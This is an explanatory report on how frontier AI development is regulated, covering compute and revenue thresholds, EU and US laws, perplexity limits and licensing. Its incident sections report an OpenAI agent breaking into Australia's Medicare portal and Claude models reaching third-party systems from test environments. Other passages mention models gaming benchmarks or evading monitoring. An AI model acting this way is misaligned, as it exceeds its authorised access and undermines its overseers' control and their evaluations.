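# Regulating the development of frontier AI models: licensing, scope, reporting and data protection

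## What frontier AI regulation covers, and how it came about

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and official agreements that govern companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for, such as writing software, summarising a medical record or answering a question about tenancy law. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, though each law defines the category differently. The rules mainly apply to the developer, the company that trains a model and decides whether to release it (the "provider" in the EU AI Act). Older and much larger bodies of law, such as medical device rules and discrimination law, cover particular products and how people use them.

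As of December 2026, the European Union and three US states have enacted frontier AI laws. The US federal government has a few draft bills and a voluntary accord with six companies. The United Kingdom has no statute, but a government institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

### From a training run to a care home

Suppose a company trains a model that ends up, a year later, drafting the daily notes in a residential care home.

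To train a frontier model, a company runs text, images and code through a neural network on many thousands of chips. With each pass, the training software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Training compute measures the size of the job as a count of arithmetic operations, in units called FLOP. Lawmakers like this count because a company can work it out before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Months of training produce a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

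Law can apply even this early. Data protection law applies if the training text includes information about identifiable living people, which text gathered from the web nearly always does. A licensing rule could forbid the training run until an authority approved it. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied earlier still, to the operators of the computing clusters, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

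The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model. Staff test it, do research with it and have it write code, which can go on for months before any customer sees it, or indefinitely if the company never releases it. A law that takes effect only when a product is sold does not cover this stage. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment.

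Developers release models in two main ways. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Users can run such a model privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Either way, release is a natural point for checks, because a developer can publish its test results beforehand and an authority with the right powers can forbid the release.

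A software firm builds the note-drafting tool on top of the model. It may first fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised data), and according to CSIS, the EU AI Act puts light transparency duties on firms that do so. The care home that buys the tool is the deployer. A care worker dictates the notes, and a resident bears the consequences if they are wrong. By this point, most of the relevant law concerns how the tool is used, including whether it counts as a medical device, who may see the record and who has to check it.

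One company can hold several of these roles. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the product's maker, and a developer whose staff use an unreleased model is in effect that model's first deployer.

### Why regulate the developer at all

Part of the case for regulating development is that one model may sit underneath thousands of products. If that model will readily explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, a rule about development has to reach only one company, while a rule about uses has to catch every product and every user. A care home using the model could not fix the flaw, since it has no access to the weights and never saw the tests. There are also few developers to supervise. According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to keep increasing model size and capability.

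The rest of the case is that rules on use may come too late, because they apply only once somebody is using a product. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened in 2026. If an authority learns a week after publication that an open-weight model is good at breaking into hospital networks, no order it gives will remove the copies already on other people's machines. This second situation is much less of a problem with a hosted model, which the developer can alter or switch off, though doing so doesn't undo earlier harm.

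However, rules for developers are a poor substitute for rules on use. Whether an AI-drafted clinical note records the right dose depends on the product, the quality of the recording and the person who checks the text. A developer on another continent knows little about any of these. Many everyday harms in health and social care similarly depend on how AI is used.

Governments may also not know enough to write good rules for developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. California responded by letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the means to check it. *Regulating the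 Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Campaigners find this too weak. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition in asking the US Senate for binding government standards, with mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). Both camps want disclosure, but they disagree about whether a government can write a sound safety standard today and how far to rely on the companies until it can.

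### The risks these laws aim at, and one case from 2026

Frontier AI laws target a short list of severe harms. CSIS finds that every US state bill in its comparison covers both help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks or other serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, where a model acts outside its developer's direction and people may be unable to correct or stop it. The state laws set the threshold for catastrophe at dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The EU regime also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation, and its definition of a serious incident includes the death of, or serious harm to, a single person. This difference matters a great deal for hospitals, where a software error might injure one patient but will almost never injure fifty.

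The evidence behind the list is strongest for cyberattack. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Biological risk is harder for outsiders to judge, because much of the testing happens inside the companies. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

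There is now a small, well-documented case of loss of control. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese's account that OpenAI's research team had set the agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Albanese, the agent tried several techniques to get the information, gained unauthorised access to the portal and opened both public and non-public files. An Agence France-Presse story, Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), gives a slightly different setting for the breach, exercises to rate the performance of AI models. In both versions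 OpenAI was using its own agent, and no customer was involved.

The delay in discovering and reporting the breach matters as much as the breach itself. OpenAI told the BBC that it learned of its model's breach only in August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". It emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, and the report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days later. As Coker notes, the portal holds non-sensitive information, and by late September there was no evidence that the agent had seen anybody's personal details. The damage was modest, far below what the US state laws define as a catastrophe. But a law that covered only outside deployers, such as hospitals and care homes, would not have applied to either the breach or the delay.

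There have been several such incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to third-party systems after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

### How the rules came about, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments spent the following year responding to it. OpenAI itself called for licences for powerful models. EU negotiators, who already had a draft AI Act, hurried to add provisions for general-purpose models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a training-compute threshold. Most later US state bills took that threshold as their reference point, and the EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark. Days after the order, the UK hosted the first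 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute.

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The EU adopted the AI Act in June. Under its original timetable, duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

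Political support for AI regulation weakened in 2025. Donald Trump's second administration made deregulation its policy, the next international summit dropped "safety" from its name, and the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, and states continued to legislate. Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047, in September, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. That month Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois followed with SB 315, which CSIS listed as recently approved in its survey through June 2026 and AEI counted as enacted in October.

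Anthropic's Mythos model led the federal government partway back toward oversight. After the model's restricted release, the White House considered requiring a review before release for the most capable models, but in June it settled for a voluntary arrangement under which companies may give the government early access. That month the government also used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

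In Congress, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, meaning that federal law would displace them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the government stop a model's release.

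The White House preferred a pledge that created no legal requirements. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, which Trump called "morally binding". A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire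 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

Meanwhile, the drafts in Congress had grown tougher. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". By 4 December there was a discussion draft of the act, alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, now without Obernolte's name. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would displace stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer's drafts.

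| Instrument | Date | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Law, in force |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Law, in force |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Law |
| US executive order on early government access to models | June 2026 | In effect; voluntary for companies |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
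| US FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026; revision by early December | Bill |
| US Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | September 2026 | In negotiation; no public text at that date |
| US SAFE AI Act | Outline 19 November 2026; draft by 4 December | Discussion draft |
| US MONITOR Act | By 4 December 2026 | Bill |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023, under its first name | Government body; tests by voluntary agreement |
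| UK frontier AI statute | None | No government bill |

The federal bills have little time left. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

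## How laws define which models and companies are covered

Every frontier AI law needs a scope threshold, a test that decides which models or companies the law covers. Training compute is the most common measure. California and New York add the company's revenue, and the European Commission can also designate individual models based on their capabilities and number of users. None of these tests directly measures how much harm a model could do, which is what lawmakers care about.

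### Counting training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which software cuts the training text. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. As the network reads a token it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about 4 more. (Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those only the parameters in use count.)

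Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

EU law sets two thresholds for the compute used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the lower one at 10^23 FLOP. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, and one above it may not, for example if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a count of at least 201 models above this threshold when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

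The upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which remains in the July 2026 text reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they can learn this before training starts.

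A developer can contest the presumption by showing, with test results or forecasts, that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The case is harder to make for a model far above the compute threshold. According to the Commission, a developer can't rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because a model with good safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment.

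California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Biden's 2023 order used the same figure, as does New York's RAISE Act, as amended. According to CSIS, Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure, and US bills often combine a high compute threshold with one for computing cost or revenue. Congress has not settled on a test. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would vary its duties with the developer's size, while an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would use 10^26 FLOP with no revenue test.

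Suppose the developer then adds 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the attempts that score well. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. Whether the model is a frontier model in California then depends on whether the law counts compute from the second stage.

California's SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and New York follows the same approach. The EU also counts later modifications. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention. A developer can't restart the EU count by calling the result a new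 model, because the Commission treats everything the same company does after the start of the main training run as part of one model's life.

| Test | Training stops at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Training continues to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model (above 10^23, and generates language, images or video) | Covered | Covered |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (above 10^25) | Covered | Covered |
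| California frontier model (above 10^26) | Not covered | Covered |
| California and New York "large frontier developer" (above 10^26, and revenue above $500 million) | Not covered | Covered if revenue is high enough |

A company that plans both stages from the start is covered by SB 53 as soon as it begins training, because the law's definition of a frontier developer includes companies that intend to use that much compute.

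### Capable models below the line

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, though the most suitable one for now. The proxy is imperfect because the relationship between a model's compute and its abilities keeps changing.

Part of this is efficiency. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's upper threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later DeepSeek used it to build R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Within weeks, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk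 designations* (2025) warned that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the EU threshold. The Act directs the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but lowering it would also catch more models that are far from the frontier.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The large model's developer has already done the expensive work of discovery, so the small model only has to imitate the results. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 and related data to train much smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Such a model won't match the large one at everything, but it can be far better at particular tasks than you would expect from the compute used to train it.

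None of these totals includes the computation done when a model is used. The 400-billion-parameter model does about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If it first writes out 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 200 times as much. The extra reasoning may let the model solve a much harder problem, but it doesn't change the model's legal status, and neither would running a thousand copies together.

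Reasoning models work through problems at length and are trained with heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A threshold designed for earlier models was bound to fit reasoning models badly.

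### Revenue and spending

A compute threshold alone could put a university or a start-up under the same rules as Google. SB 53 therefore has two tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", but most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company can't avoid these duties by moving its model into a subsidiary with no sales.

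The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, with a separate rule for distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

Both measures are easy to verify from a company's accounts. Revenue is a worse guide to risk than spending, because an AI company can have enormous computing power long before it has customers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 with no product on sale. If such a company trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, California would impose only the lighter set of duties on it. A spending test would cover the company, but it would also need regular revision because a fixed sum buys more computing every year.

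A small firm that publishes an efficient open-weight model can fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. From 2027, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates.

### Users, capability and designation

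The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. CSIS counts this power among the main differences from the American approach. The Act's criteria, reprinted in the compliance firm Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the model's size, the quality or size of its training data, its compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

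A user count measures how widely a model's errors can spread, which compute does not. If a mediocre model drafts the notes in thousands of clinics and care homes, one recurring error can affect many patients, even if the model took little compute to train. But user counts don't help with catastrophic misuse, which may take only one user. They also come too late to cover models that a developer uses internally before release.

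In EU law, the main test is formally a model's measured capability. A model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Reaching the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The European Commission interprets the definition as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model could therefore drop out of the definition because competitors have overtaken it, even though it would be just as able to help someone culture a pathogen as it was the year before.

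Setting a capability threshold that triggers legal duties is even harder. Someone has to choose the tests, and a company just above the threshold has an incentive to dispute the choice. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate scores, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold might instead prefer a model that underperforms on the official test. A rule that applies before training also has to rely on a forecast, because the model does not yet exist to be tested.

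Designation avoids some of these problems by allowing the Commission to use judgement, but it depends on the Commission noticing the right model in time and having the staff to make a case. LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced for the task in early 2025. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and by then a small firm's open-weight model may already be on thousands of computers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, a designated developer can ask for reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

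### Modified and open-weight models

The care-home software firm from the previous section fine-tuned a model that another company had trained. If the law treated every such firm as a developer, thousands of small companies would have to assess the risks of models they barely understand.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider under EU rules only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

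The threshold for the example's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model is therefore 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the software firm fine-tunes all 400 billion parameters on a billion tokens of care notes, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This is one 5,000th of the threshold, so the firm does not become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider.

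The one-third test is sensible for a model adapted for care homes, but it does not cover someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. Doing so takes very little compute, yet it may change the risk more than a long and expensive round of extra training. The broader wording, about a significant change in systemic risk, could cover such a case. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

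California's law has a similar effect but uses a different definition. A person or company that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it does not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP of compute.

Publishing the weights does not take a model outside either regime. The EU partially exempts developers of free and open-source models, who need not prepare the usual technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

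The conditions are also stricter than the everyday meaning of "open". A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences have done. A model also fails if people can reach it only through its maker's paid or advertising-funded website. A licence may include narrow safety restrictions. SB 53 has no open-weight exemption, but its revenue test exempts many smaller firms that publish weights from the heavier duties.

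The EU duties generally begin when a developer places a model on the market, so they may not cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before that point. However, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use of a model in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that built its own model and used it to decide on loans would be covered. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research would have a better argument that it was not.

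### Regulating companies instead of models

The repeated patching of model definitions has led some people to question whether laws should be based on models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should define which companies are covered instead. Rules would apply to a developer once its spending on AI research and development passed some large amount, regardless of how much compute it used for any particular model.

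The case for covering companies according to their spending rests partly on the failures described above. If reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use matter more each year, a threshold tied to one training run will need constant revision. The handful of companies at the frontier, however, are easy to identify by what they spend. A spending threshold would also exempt small companies and academics.

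The deeper argument is that many of the risks come from how the organisation is run. A thief might steal the weights or the methods for producing them. Staff might give an unreleased model too much access to outside systems. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the important factors were how OpenAI supervised its agents and how quickly it checked the logs. No calculation about the model's training would have helped. Banking supervisors already take roughly this approach, examining the whole bank as well as its individual products.

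A law that covers companies by size will not cover a strong model trained by a company with modest spending, such as DeepSeek, however dangerous the model is. Defenders of this approach can answer that cheap models mostly reproduce what the big laboratories did some months earlier, so the authorities will already know what to expect. That helps with planning, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the smaller company test its model before publishing the weights.

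Thresholds based on company size can also cover the wrong firms. A carmaker may spend billions on AI for driving without building anything that could help with a biological weapon. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, gives reasons like these for caution about thresholds based on general company characteristics such as headcount. It favors starting with training compute and combining it with other measures.

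SB 53 combines both approaches, using compute to identify the companies that build frontier models and revenue to identify the large ones. Letting companies qualify as large by either revenue or spending would achieve much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, including coverage of well-funded laboratories with no customers. It would still miss small firms with efficient models, which seem hard to cover without something like the EU's designation power.

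### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would compare their models by how well they predict text. The proposal is for voluntary limits agreed between companies, and no law uses the measure.

Developers build a model's general abilities in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They score the model on text it has not seen by recording the probability, p, that it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

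Perplexity is an attractive alternative to compute because it measures what training achieved rather than what went into it. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a survey of reactions in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, making this point in a personal capacity.

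Pachocki published OpenAI's own record back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, another name for the loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to pass an agreed limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki also expects models at that level to be more aware of when they are being tested, which is a reason not to rely on capability tests alone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards required before each increase.

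Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

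| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models and the other three are practically tied, yet o3 is by far the most capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a milder version of this pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss also hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit on perplexity would have reflected very little of the progress in that period.

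Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the evaluation. Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. For now, according to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

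The last objection is that companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and can teach it to please whatever scores it. Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous route. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a related worry from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

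A rough estimate of how much a perplexity cap would slow progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which compared open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the leading closed models, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies under a real cap would work harder on everything else than they did when perplexity was uncapped.

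That is still a substantial effect for a single number, and Kaplan doesn't reject loss outright. In oaoage's account, Anthropic would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. The last is close to what worries both companies most. An outside authority would also find it the hardest to check, because the evidence is largely how a company's own researchers spend their time.

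## Licensing and approval before training or release

The strictest thing a law can do is forbid companies to train or release the models it covers without permission from a public authority. No law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a licence to train a frontier model or to release a general-purpose model.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before continuing. The laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI. The US federal government has deliberately avoided licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the voluntary early-access scheme, states that its section on frontier models authorises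 no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how British governments have regulated the use of AI but not its development. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate development too, but has not introduced a bill.

People keep proposing licences for frontier AI because other dangerous industries have them. Airlines, nuclear power stations, drug manufacturers and banks all need permission before they start operating.

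### The steps of a licence

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* has the most detailed procedure of any American bill. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

Under the bill, the process starts when a developer wants to release a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations and is either general-purpose or designed for outputs in fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. The developer runs an evaluation designed by a new office in the Department of Commerce, then files the results with a written notice. The office can ask for any further material it needs. The developer must also report on its cybersecurity and red-teaming, which means attacking its own model to find flaws.

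An Under Secretary with a background in national security makes the decision based on whether the developer has done enough to limit chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. To judge this, the office first sets a baseline of what a person could do without access to such a model. The office cannot require the evaluation to cover any other kind of risk, so a model's tendency to ignore instructions would count only if it contributed to one of those five.

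The office has 90 days to finish a review. If the safeguards fall short, it can prohibit the release but must explain why. The developer can then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, either of which may take another 90 days. Anyone who knowingly releases a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison, and breaking the bill's other rules can cost up to $1 million a day.

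Strictly speaking, this is a veto rather than a licence. The office may review a model but doesn't have to, and the text doesn't require the developer to delay release while waiting for a decision. Under a licence, the developer would need approval before releasing the model.

The Romney bill barely covers what happens after approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed case for licensing by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggests that a developer should keep its licence only while it meets safety standards. These could include protecting model weights from theft, keeping a register of safety incidents and assessing risks before each new training run. If new evidence of dangerous abilities emerged after release, the developer would repeat the assessment and update its safeguards.

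The authority could revoke the licence in the worst cases, as bank supervisors can. The paper's example is a company that ignores a regulator's instructions and keeps releasing models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage. Revocation would work well against a hosted model, but not against open weights that people have already downloaded.

The Romney bill sets no renewal date for licenses. This matters less than it would for a nuclear reactor, because developers replace their models often. It is harder to decide which updates to a model need a new application.

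### Companies, training runs, releases and internal use

A company licence resembles a banking licence. The authority examines the applicant's security, staff and procedures, and a successful applicant can then train several models. Nobody has to forecast what a particular model will be able to do, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous one.

A training licence applies to one run, before the model exists, so the authority can assess only the developer's plans, such as how much compute it intends to use, how it will protect the weights and under what conditions it would stop. Anderljung and colleagues think such a licence may be worthwhile because somebody could steal a model before its release. They cite two American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register,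 pass security checks and accept inspections.

A release licence can rest on much better evidence than a training licence, because the authority can test the finished model. But it comes too late to prevent theft during training, and it does not cover a model that the company keeps for itself.

A licence for internal deployment would fill that gap by requiring permission before a developer's own staff use a model. Neither the Romney bill nor the later Hawley and Blumenthal bill requires this, since both define "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. A rule about release would not have covered OpenAI's use of the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. It is hard to decide where internal deployment begins, because a developer has to run a model to test it. A workable rule might allow tests on isolated machines and require permission before the model gets access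 to the internet.

### From the 2023 proposals to a testing bill

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known call for licensing at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, when he proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, cites similar testimony from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted "certain guarantees of security" before companies deployed models. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI within days of Altman's hearing, argued that his plan wasn't ready.

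Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licensing in their paper that July than its reputation as a licensing proposal might suggest. They wrote that licensing the models of the time could impose burdens disproportionate to the risks. They thought it would be justified only for the most dangerous activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. In the meantime, they wanted governments to invest in standards and in ways of testing models.

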